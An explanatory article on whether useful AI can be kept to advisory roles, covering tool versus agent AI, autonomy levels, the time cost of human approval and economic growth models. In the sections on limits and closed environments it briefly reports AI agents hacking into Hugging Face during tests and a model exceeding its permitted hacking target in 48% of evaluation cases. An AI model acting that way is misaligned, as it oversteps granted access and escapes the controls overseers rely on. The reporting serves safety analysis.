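# Can economically valuable AI be kept away from critical authority?

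## What authority means for an AI system

An AI system's authority is its power to cause effects without a further human decision. A chatbot that answers a tax question leaves the filing to the taxpayer, while a program with access to a company's bank account can move the money itself. More authority lets a system do more work and also more damage, so one long-standing proposal in AI safety is to keep capable systems as advisers and leave the acting to people. Whether that could last depends on how much of AI's value comes from advice and how much requires the system to act.

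An AI system that handles refund requests could have any of four grades of authority. At the lowest, it reads the complaint and the returns policy and tells a clerk that the customer seems to qualify, and the clerk decides and makes the payment. At the second, it fills in the account and the amount, then stops at an approval step until a person allows the refund. At the third, it issues refunds itself within a limit, such as up to $100 on goods returned within thirty days, and passes all other requests to a manager. At the highest, it issues any refund it chooses.

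The same model, making the same assessment of a customer's claim, can operate at all four grades. The grades differ only in where the last human decision falls. When the system suggests or prepares a refund, a person decides on each one and the system has no authority. When it can issue refunds within a limit, the last human decision is the rule that set the limit. When it can issue any refund, the last human decision was to connect it to the payment system.

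ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes an imagined case in which an agent pays a refund in seconds and closes the case. The finance department later finds that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the item was never returned. The article's remedy combines grades of authority: the agent drafts replies freely, issues refunds within conditions, and refers disputed or larger claims to a manager. The article also cautions that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss, and that instructing an agent to respect a spending limit gives little protection if the payment system lets the agent exceed it. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* reports that payments companies expect to use a similar arrangement, in which software acts within limits that people set and employees handle the cases outside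 them.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a more formal scale, similar to the refund grades, in which an agent may observe only, propose actions, act after approval, or act alone within set limits. Its top level lets the agent delegate bounded authority to other actors, rather than giving it unlimited discretion. An agent with this power needs a limit that also covers the actors it delegates to.

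### What a system can have authority over

Authority matters most over money, code, operations and physical processes. Authority over money is the power to pay, transfer or trade. Authority over code is the power to change software or run it. Authority over operations covers the running of an organisation, including its records, customer accounts, messages and scheduled jobs. Authority over physical processes includes control of machines, vehicles, chemical plants and medical devices.

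An organisation can grant each of these separately, and within each it can grant read access without write access. Some personal finance tools already work this way. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google's Gemini gained a read-only feature for analysing a user's spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November 2026. Such a system can tell its user which subscriptions to cancel but cannot cancel them.

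Some speech is hard to place in this scheme because it is also an act. A customer-service chatbot with no access to payments may still commit its owner by promising a refund. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that chatbots are already covered by the law on apparent authority, under which a business is responsible for what its representative seems entitled to promise. If courts accept this, a company that deploys a chatbot it considers purely advisory has given it some authority over money.

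Critical authority is authority whose misuse could cause harm too large or too fast to correct afterwards, so whether authority is critical depends largely on whether people can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reversibility depends on what the tool does and how practical a rollback is, regardless of who authorised the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which is reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, with an agent that generates and executes control commands for a chemical process, which is not. An approval step lowers the chance that a bad command goes out, but once it has gone out, its effect on the plant is the same whoever approved it.

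Authority that looks trivial for a single action can become critical when a system acts quickly and repeats a mistake before anyone checks. A shop can absorb one wrong $100 refund, but a thousand issued overnight would cost it $100,000.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to popularize the idea of withholding authority from very capable AI. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent and overlooked the possibility of building it as a tool.

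Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. More generally, he described tools and agents as programs that both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then shows its user what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent executes A. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this.

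Karnofsky expected a tool that only displays its results to be safe, partly because it cannot act, so a person can reject a bad plan. He also argued that such a tool is not instructed to maximise anything through what it displays, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive. The argument about acting has held up better. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, do not score a list of options and show the scores, as a route planner can, and users cannot inspect their calculations as Karnofsky had in mind. There is still a choice between displaying and executing, but it is now made mostly in the software around the model, which either prints the output on a screen or passes it to a browser, a terminal or a bank. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same interface within one chat product can both answer questions and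 act autonomously on websites, so users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real transaction.

Karnofsky also anticipated the pressure to drop the restriction. In the full passage, which a reader reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he allowed that a tool might gradually gain autonomy over data collection as its makers removed steps of human review that had proved to work as intended. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power and outrun rival teams. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a large concession, because the safety of tool AI then depends on measures outside the tool. Gwern Branwen's later reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, goes further and calls reliance on tools a highly unstable equilibrium, for economic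 reasons related to the value of approval steps.

### Levels of autonomy

Karnofsky distinguishes two cases, and current products fall between them. An agent, as the term is now used, is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents differ widely in how often they consult anyone along the way. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort them by the role left to the user. They keep the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) the same, and vary only how the agent and user interact.

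| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share out the tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and feedback as it goes |
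| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when something blocks it, when it needs a password, or for sign-off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Authority requires both autonomy and agency. The calculator agent therefore has almost no authority, and an agent with access to a bank account has none as long as a person really decides on every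 payment.

Authority is less clearly separate from capability at level 4 than at other levels. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent makes that judgement, the strength of the limit depends on its ability to recognise such actions and its willingness to ask. They also warn that a level 4 agent that can earn revenue after an approval that takes the user no effort carries similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it alone, although a test of unaided performance would rate the level 4 agent as safer.

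ExxonMobil provides some evidence that a firm can give an AI system less authority than it is capable of handling. Zheng and colleagues rate each system separately on what it can do and what it may do, and describe two deployments. The first helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It is capable of acting under supervision, but the company limits it to giving advice because engineers cannot check its conclusions against any independent record and cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The second finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole workflow unsupervised, but people approve its consequential actions because a badly judged repair job can corrupt downstream data systems. These are a company's accounts of its own decisions, and Zheng and colleagues leave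 evaluation of their rating framework to future work, so the accounts do not establish what the company loses by restricting the systems. Not every restriction is meant to be permanent, and parts of the oil-field system's work may move up to supervised action as automatic checks mature.

Products on general sale rank higher. Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, as documented up to the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people configured the agents closely at the design stage, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with no person involved while they worked. Approval steps were concentrated where mistakes are serious. Some command-line coding tools asked before editing files or running commands, and some browser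 agents asked only before logins and payments.

The index cannot show how much AI use is advisory, because it includes only agents that reach at least level 2. Its ratings also rest on public documents, not tests of behaviour. Level 5 describes the user's role, not the extent of the agent's power. A marketing agent that updates customer records with nobody watching is at level 5, but it may have access to only one database. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place several commercial products at the top level. They disagree mostly because the scales measure different things: some grade the agent's performance on tasks, others its role or the user's.

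### When withholding authority is a stable strategy

Withholding critical authority from AI can work as a lasting safety strategy only if the AI still provides enough economic value, the limit actually withholds that authority, and nobody gains by breaking the limit.

For AI to be economically valuable without critical authority, enough value has to remain in advisory use, where AI produces information or proposals and a person decides and acts. For example, a refund clerk who must read every case the system has already read may save little time. The sections on the human approval step and economy-wide estimates discuss this condition in general. Those on code and computer operations, physical systems and medicine, and AI research examine it where the stakes are highest.

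The limit must also withhold authority in practice. Customers who want an agent to look over their spending may give it their bank login, which allows it to do far more. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, US rules on consumer transfers presume that a payment is authorised once the customer has supplied the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. The agent then has authority to do whatever the login allows. An adviser also has de facto authority if people follow its recommendations without an effective check. The sections on payments, on designs that limit permissions and losses, and on advice that humans cannot check examine how well real limits work. A system able to take authority without permission would defeat any such limit. According to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), OpenAI's agents took authority this way when they hacked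 into the AI platform Hugging Face during tests that went wrong.

Finally, nobody should gain by breaking the limit. Suppose a firm earns v from a system that advises and w from the same system with authority. Dropping the limit brings the firm w − v, minus what it expects to pay for accidents and penalties. The firm does not count harm to other people, so a limit can be worth keeping for everyone together but not for any one firm. Liability rules change this calculation. TechRadar reports that Citibank, JPMorgan and Bank of America now hold customers responsible for whatever a third-party agent does in their accounts, which gives customers a reason to be careful but gives the agent's developer less of one. The smaller v is relative to w, the more a firm gains from defection, which means gaining an advantage over others by dropping a limit they keep. The section on voluntary limits under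 competition covers whether such restraint has held.

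## Why a human approval step limits the value of AI

The gain from giving an AI system authority depends largely on how much time people would otherwise spend approving its work. The basic calculation is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out the benefit of speeding up one part of a program. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s is, the whole job cannot become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster, because the unchanged part takes as long as before.

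Suppose a task takes ten hours, one of which a person spends approving the result. If an AI system does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, in 0.09 hours, the task takes 1.09 hours, a 9.2-fold gain. However much the AI improves, the gain will stay below 10-fold because the approval still takes an hour. If the AI also did the approval 100 times faster, the task would take 0.1 hours, a 100-fold gain.

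| Speed of the AI compared with a person | With an hour of human approval | With no human approval | Extra gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 hours (5.3-fold gain) | 1 hour (10-fold gain) | 1.9-fold |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours (9.2-fold gain) | 0.1 hours (100-fold gain) | 10.9-fold |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 hours (9.9-fold gain) | 0.01 hours (1,000-fold gain) | 101-fold |

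The incentive to remove the human approver grows as the AI improves, even if approval never takes longer than an hour. A firm whose AI works 10 times faster than its staff roughly doubles its speed by dropping the approval step, which may not justify the risk. When the AI works 1,000 times faster, approval takes up 99% of the total task time.

These multiples can exaggerate the loss. A firm with a fixed number of such tasks saves 8.91 hours on each one with the approval step and 9.9 hours without it, so it keeps 90% of the saving. The multiples matter more to a firm that can sell everything it produces. In an eight-hour day, one person working with the AI would finish about seven of these tasks. The AI alone would finish 80, and the firm could run more copies of it without hiring anyone. The section on economy-wide estimates covers growth models, which are used to estimate how much such extra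 output would be worth to a whole economy.

Some AI systems are valuable mainly because they are fast. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of trading, and a rival without an overseer will trade first. Gwern argues that firms will therefore prefer agents, which replace the slow human. He also thinks this explains the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop. When the software went wrong, losses could mount before anyone understood the problem.

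### The cost of checking

Amdahl's law takes for granted that the AI's work is good enough to approve. When it may not be, a person can try the AI, check what it produces, and do the task from scratch if the output fails the check:

expected time = model time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Suppose the model takes 0.1 hours, checking its output takes 1 hour, and a person working alone would take 7 hours. If the AI succeeds half the time and the person does the task by hand when it fails, the expected time is 0.1 + 1 + 3.5 = 4.6 hours, a gain of about 1.5-fold. At 90% success it is 1.8 hours, or 3.9-fold. Even an AI that never failed would give only a 6.4-fold gain, because the person would still spend an hour checking. Trying the AI saves time only if it succeeds more than about 16% of the time, because the expected work saved must exceed the 1.1 hours spent running and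 checking it. Using the output unchecked would be 70 times faster than doing the task by hand, but no errors would be caught.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, applied this formula to professional work. The study collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Other experts in each occupation then compared a model's finished work with a professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks with timings, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version.

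| Model | Wins against the professional | Speed-up ignoring review | Speed-up with one try, a check and a redo | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold | 0.46-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.28-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold | 1.39-fold |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals did, but an expert who tried it once, checked the result and redid the failures would have saved only about 11% of their time. Checking and redoing the work also reduced the cost advantage from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper. Using GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down, because its work won only 12.5% of comparisons and a review that takes 27% as long as the task saves time only if the model succeeds more than 27% of the time.

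At GPT-5's level, most of the lost speed-up comes from redoing failed work rather than from review. Of the 360 minutes an expert would expect to spend, the model takes about 4, the review 109 and the redone work 246. A more reliable model would therefore help more than a faster check. At a 90% success rate, the redone work would fall to about 40 minutes, and review would take up roughly 70% of the remaining time. Even if the model never failed, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6-fold. Review becomes the main obstacle only as AI becomes reliable, when users also have the most reason to think review is unnecessary.

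The study's assumptions are unfavourable to the models in several ways. A model succeeds only if an expert prefers its work to a professional's, which is a high standard for everyday use. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and only about 29% of ratings called it bad or catastrophic. If only those cases needed redoing, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2 times. The review times also come from experts grading a task for the first time, and people would get quicker with practice and write better requests after a failed attempt. The comparison also leaves out the time someone would need to review the professionals' own work.

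However, the study does not include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the failures, or roughly 2% of all GPT-5's work. At that rate, an expert would have to review about 55 pieces of work to catch one catastrophic error, which would take about 100 hours and cost about $4,700 at the study's average of $86 a review. A firm that expected such an error to cost less than that might reasonably skip the check, if it could also accept the less serious bad work that would get through. But $4,700 is a small cost for preventing an error that could empty a bank account or wreck a chemical plant. This estimate assumes that the expert catches the error, and the section on code and computer operations covers how carefully people approve work in practice.

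Newer models score better on this kind of work, but a better score does not by itself show how much time a model saves when a person checks its work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, which ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. In September 2026, however, it found that OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Such a ranking cannot replace the success rate in the formula, because the success rate depends on how often a person would accept the work.

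A human checker can also make the result worse. In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, many of them no longer grandmasters, mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by his account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The formula includes only the time that a person's check adds, but in chess the check came to add errors too. Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine, though, because the rules are fixed and the program can look many moves ahead.

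### Why adjoining steps are worth more than scattered ones

Most jobs consist of many steps, and the value of AI depends on how many of them a person must check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that assigns each step to a person or an AI. When the AI does a single step, a person checks the output and has it try again until the output is right. When the AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the last one. The expected checking time for a chain is the time needed to check its last step once, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Adding a step to a chain makes failure more likely but adds no check to each attempt.

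One of their worked examples has three steps, with costs in units of working time:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time for one check of the AI's work | AI success rate | Cheaper option on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person (25, against 26.3) |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person (6, against 11.7) |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4, against 8) |

If the firm assigns each of the three steps to the person or the AI, whichever does it more cheaply, the total cost is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final output, the cost falls to 15.6. The AI gets the whole chain right only about a quarter of the time, so the person expects to check about four times, but each check costs 4 units and the firm avoids spending 25 on having a person do the first step. The firm also gives the AI the second step, which it does badly, because stopping for a person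 there would break the chain.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another example, a workflow has two steps that the AI does fairly well (each costs 8 units by hand and 6 to check, with a 70% success rate) and two that it does badly (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If good and bad steps alternate, the AI is not worth using on any of them, and the total cost is 28. If the two good steps are adjacent, the AI can do both with a single check. This lowers their expected cost from 16 to 12.2 and the total to 24.2.

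A rule requiring approval after every step would have the same effect as scattering the steps. In this example, a person who had to check both good steps separately would spend 8.6 units on each, more than doing them by hand, so the firm would stop using the AI. Such a rule wastes more time as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needing an hour of human work or 12 minutes of checking. If the AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time, checking every step takes 2.5 hours and checking only the end takes 1.9 hours. At 99% success, checking every step takes about 2 hours and checking only the end takes about 13 minutes. Demirer and colleagues also find that the return on better AI comes in jumps. In their two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI can do the easier step half the time, and then gives it only that step. The firm chains the two steps only when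 the AI succeeds at the easier one about 92% of the time. The return on further improvement jumps at both points and shrinks in between. A firm could therefore lose little from its approval steps for a long time and then, after a modest improvement in the AI, lose a lot.

In the model, mistakes only waste time. It assumes that the final check catches every error, that steps fail independently, and that the AI can rerun a failed chain. These assumptions suit a data analysis, which an AI can repeat from the beginning, but not a chain whose second step sends a payment, because the money is gone before anyone checks the last step. The argument for removing intermediate checks therefore applies mainly to steps that only produce input for the next step. An AI can do many such steps without having any authority, as long as a person decides what happens to the final output.

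Evidence from current AI use fits the model but does not yet show large gains. Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of the tasks in each occupation with records of what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. Runs of neighbouring tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks or moved tasks between similar occupations. Most runs were still a single task, so people come in after most AI steps. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did, after controlling for differences between occupational groups or types of activity. That is a sizeable difference, since AI did about 13% of the tasks overall. The database does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model to order them. They found a similar but weaker pattern in business processes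 whose order practitioners had recorded. The data cannot show whether people come in so often because the AI is unreliable, because firms have not reorganised, or because firms want a person there.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's second argument against tool AI applies even if approval takes no time. He holds that a system that can act will also become better at giving advice, because methods for choosing actions also help it think. An agent can do everything a tool does by only answering questions, so he reasons that with enough training data the best agent should match or beat the best tool.

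Gwern describes uses for choosing actions at every stage of building and running an AI system. While answering a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and ask for new data where it is most uncertain. Other systems can choose its design. The network can also learn by trying things out. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions not found in human games. A system that learns only from records of human experts seldom sees the mistakes experts avoid, and may not know how to respond to them.

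Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied in online comments that intelligence and agency come from different parts of a system. By his estimate, predicting the next word of existing text accounts for about 99.9% of the computation used to build a model such as GPT-3.5. Training on that scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every update. On this view, agents are a small addition to a large non-agentic predictor, and Barak expects the two to specialise, with the predictor doing most of the intellectual work. He did not claim that tools would be as profitable as agents or that people must always stay in the loop. His reply therefore challenges the claim that intelligence comes from acting, but not Gwern's economic argument.

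The balance of training may have moved towards Gwern's view since then. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its 2026 model, OpenAI credits large investments in both pre-training (the prediction stage Barak describes) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. OpenAI does not give the split, so we can't tell from the page how much of Astra's ability comes from each.

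In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler answers the economic argument. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services that each do a bounded task, with no need for a single general agent. Gwern summarises the book's conclusion as narrow tools winning economically despite the benefits of agency. Bounded services do limit what any one system can do, but work still has to pass from one service to the next. If people pass it on, each handover adds human time, and Amdahl's law again limits the overall speedup. If software does it, the services together can carry out a long series of actions without a human decision. Firms therefore have a reason to automate the handovers wherever the services are reliable.

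Testing the same model with and without tools shows part of what it gains from being able to act. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of results on 2,500 very difficult academic questions, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone. With web search, web pages and the ability to run code, it answered 64.7% correctly, making about 18% fewer errors. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. The benefit is moderate, and differences between models can be as large. OpenAI's tables for the same exam include a score of 59.1% without tools, which is higher than the 57.2% that OpenAI lists for Astra with them.

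Work that requires exploration gains more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a system has to discover by acting. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The gap shows how much a model's results can depend on what it can do with its own memory, one of the kinds of internal action on Gwern's list. It does not measure the value of tools, because Astra could act in both conditions.

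None of these tests fully isolates the effect of acting, because a model that takes an exam without tools still has what it learned by using them in training. The results support Gwern's claim that action improves thinking, though the support is stronger for exploration than for exam questions. They do not show that the system needs power over anything outside the test.

### Acting in a closed environment

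An AI system can take thousands of actions without a human decision and still have no authority, if it acts in a closed environment. There, its actions affect only a simulation, a game or an isolated computer, and nothing reaches the outside world until a person releases it. Gwern's case for more intelligent agents depends mostly on actions of this kind, such as choosing what to concentrate on, which examples to train on and which network design to use. These all happen inside the developer's computers, as did AlphaGo's games against itself.

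Letting an AI system do more work before a person sees the result can also make approval faster. In GDPval, OpenAI's researchers instructed GPT-5 to convert its documents and slides into images and inspect them before submitting, and the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The share of slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often, which by the study's formula saves about 20 minutes per task. A person still decided whether to use the result.

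AI systems can also use computers in isolation. Astra scored 72.6% on a version of OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary desktop software, that runs without internet access. It took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored 65.7%. A firm could have such a system prepare changes on a copy of its records, then have a person approve the finished changes. The approval step would still take time, as the formula describes, but the firm would keep all the benefit of letting the system act while it works.

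Web search usually reads from the outside world without changing it, although a search request can reveal what its user is working on. Some systems, however, must affect the real world to learn. YouTube improved its recommendations by moving from a model that predicted the next video a person would watch to one trained by reinforcement learning, which considered how a recommendation changed what people watched later. According to a talk Gwern quotes, this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The system could learn those effects only by choosing what real people saw, with nobody approving each choice. That is a form of authority, though a single bad recommendation does little harm. A simulation could replace such experience only if it predicted human behaviour well.

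Developers also have to make sure that an AI can't get out of its closed environment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a hard or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. In those cases, only a control outside the model could have kept Sol to its permitted target.

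## Economy-wide estimates of what advisory AI would give up

Few economists have compared an economy where AI only advises with one where it acts. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), most have studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. An exception is Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), which models two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents work without supervision, do any job at least as well as a person, and can copy themselves.

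### How the RAND model works

Each world has its own production function, a formula that turns an economy's resources into output:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α is 0.35, so a 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.35%, and a 1% increase in labour or technology raises it by 0.65%. Agent World adds N, the number of AI agents, and ω, the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Because the formula adds agents to people, an economy can enlarge its workforce by buying computers.

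The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy owns. The economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in hardware each year, while the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of hardware, to represent agents helping to create more agents.

The level of technology, A, grows through research according to the formula dA/dt = λ × R × A^φ. R is research effort, λ is a constant set so that productivity grows by 0.9% in 2025, and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and each time A doubles, the economy needs about 46% more research effort to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside human ones,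 and each does as much research as 1 to 20 people.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, picking the uncertain values at random from their ranges each time.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World | | 1.00 | 3.55 |

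Agent World grows faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, but the median gap is 2.6 points. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy ends up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's, compared with an average of 3.55 times. The average is higher because a few runs produce far larger economies, some by several orders of magnitude. In a simple average of 1,000 runs, a single economy 1,000 times as large as Tool World's would raise the ratio by about one.

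The median gain is roughly what an economy would get from a second workforce. If agents made no discoveries, they would have to add labor equal to about 65% of the human workforce to make output 1.65 times as large if capital grew in proportion, or 116% if capital did not grow.

Agent World does worse than the world without agents in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 points a year on average. This happens when agents are few and not much better than people. The formula for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give human researchers, although the report describes such tools as available in both worlds. If the simulations follow the formula, that omission would help explain the shortfall.

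The number of agents that a unit of computing hardware can support has the largest effect on the gap, and Sytsma calls the range used for that number highly speculative. The simulations assume that an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 units of computing. By the appendix's figures, an agent with the computing needs of a human brain would use about a quarter of a unit a day. If that is closer to the truth, there could be far more agents and a much larger gap.

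### Why small shares of AI researchers add little

Sytsma also grouped the runs by the share of Agent World's researchers that were AI agents. Where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they made up more than 90%, it was growing much faster by 2045, but the report gives three figures for the gap: more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, at least 25 in the summary, and more than 30 in the results. All three describe growth at the end of the period, not the 20-year average.

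In the runs with more than 90% AI researchers, productivity growth falls below its initial rate around 2037 to 2040, which the report attributes to ideas getting harder to find. Growth recovers after 2042, once there are enough agents to make up for the growing difficulty, and reaches 1.4 times its initial rate by 2045.

Part of the threshold follows from the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If each AI researcher does as much research as one person, a workforce in which AIs make up a share s does 1/(1 − s) times as much research as its human members would alone. That multiple is 1.33 when s is 25%, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

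The grouping does not show what would happen if a country limited the share of agents in its laboratories. In runs with many AI researchers, agents are also cheap and hardware is plentiful, so agents do much of the ordinary work too, and some of the extra growth comes from that work. A country that used agents freely in production but kept half its researchers human might grow much faster than the 50% group suggests.

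*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar pattern in AI research. When AI can do only some of the tasks, growth slows as people become the limiting factor. More capable AI sustains the acceleration only if the supply of automated research labour also grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and computing power to the possible bottlenecks, so replacing every human researcher might not be enough to sustain the acceleration.

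### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also asks how much the tool path's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for slower growth. The calculation sums each run's output from 2025 to 2045 at an 8% discount rate, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as about 21 cents in 2025. Sytsma then calculates the guaranteed amount a planner would accept in place of Agent World's uncertain outcomes, and how much larger Tool World's output would have to be to match it.

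A planner who cares little about risk would need Tool World's output to be 23% higher to consider it as good as Agent World, an increase worth 2.8 times GDP in 2025. A very cautious planner would need 10%, or 1.2 times GDP. The cautious planner needs less because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few runs with exceptionally good outcomes, which this planner gives little weight.

These amounts are easier to judge when converted into a risk of disaster. For the planner who cares least about risk, the economic advantage of agents would disappear if they had about a 10% chance of wiping out all output over the period. Planners only moderately more cautious would accept no such chance, because the report's utility function treats zero output as infinitely bad for them. This comparison counts only lost output, with no separate value for human lives.

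The 2045 cut-off keeps the required amounts low. If the growth gap continued after 2045, safety would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. The report also estimates that if agents became able to multiply themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of GDP in the median run, with a range of 20% to 380%. At the median, a two-year delay for safety work would cost as much as the most cautious planner would give up by choosing tools. A company or country that captured even a small part of the gain from getting there earlier would have a strong reason to hurry.

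### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions

Tool World and Agent World differ in the capability of their AI as well as its authority. Tool World has narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World has artificial general intelligence. The 3.8-point gap therefore includes the value of having much better AI, so it does not measure what would be lost by requiring human approval for the same AI's actions. Neither world includes a highly capable adviser whose proposals people approve.

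AI is also missing from Tool World's production function. It affects output only by making researchers more productive, and researchers start out as about 0.5% of the workforce. In the model, a tool that helps an accountant or a nurse adds nothing directly to output. Yet Sytsma justifies the range for research tools with evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across various occupations and tasks. If advice made the average worker 14% more productive by 2045, output would be about 9% higher even without extra capital. At 60%, output would be about 36% higher, compared with 3% from the tools in the model.

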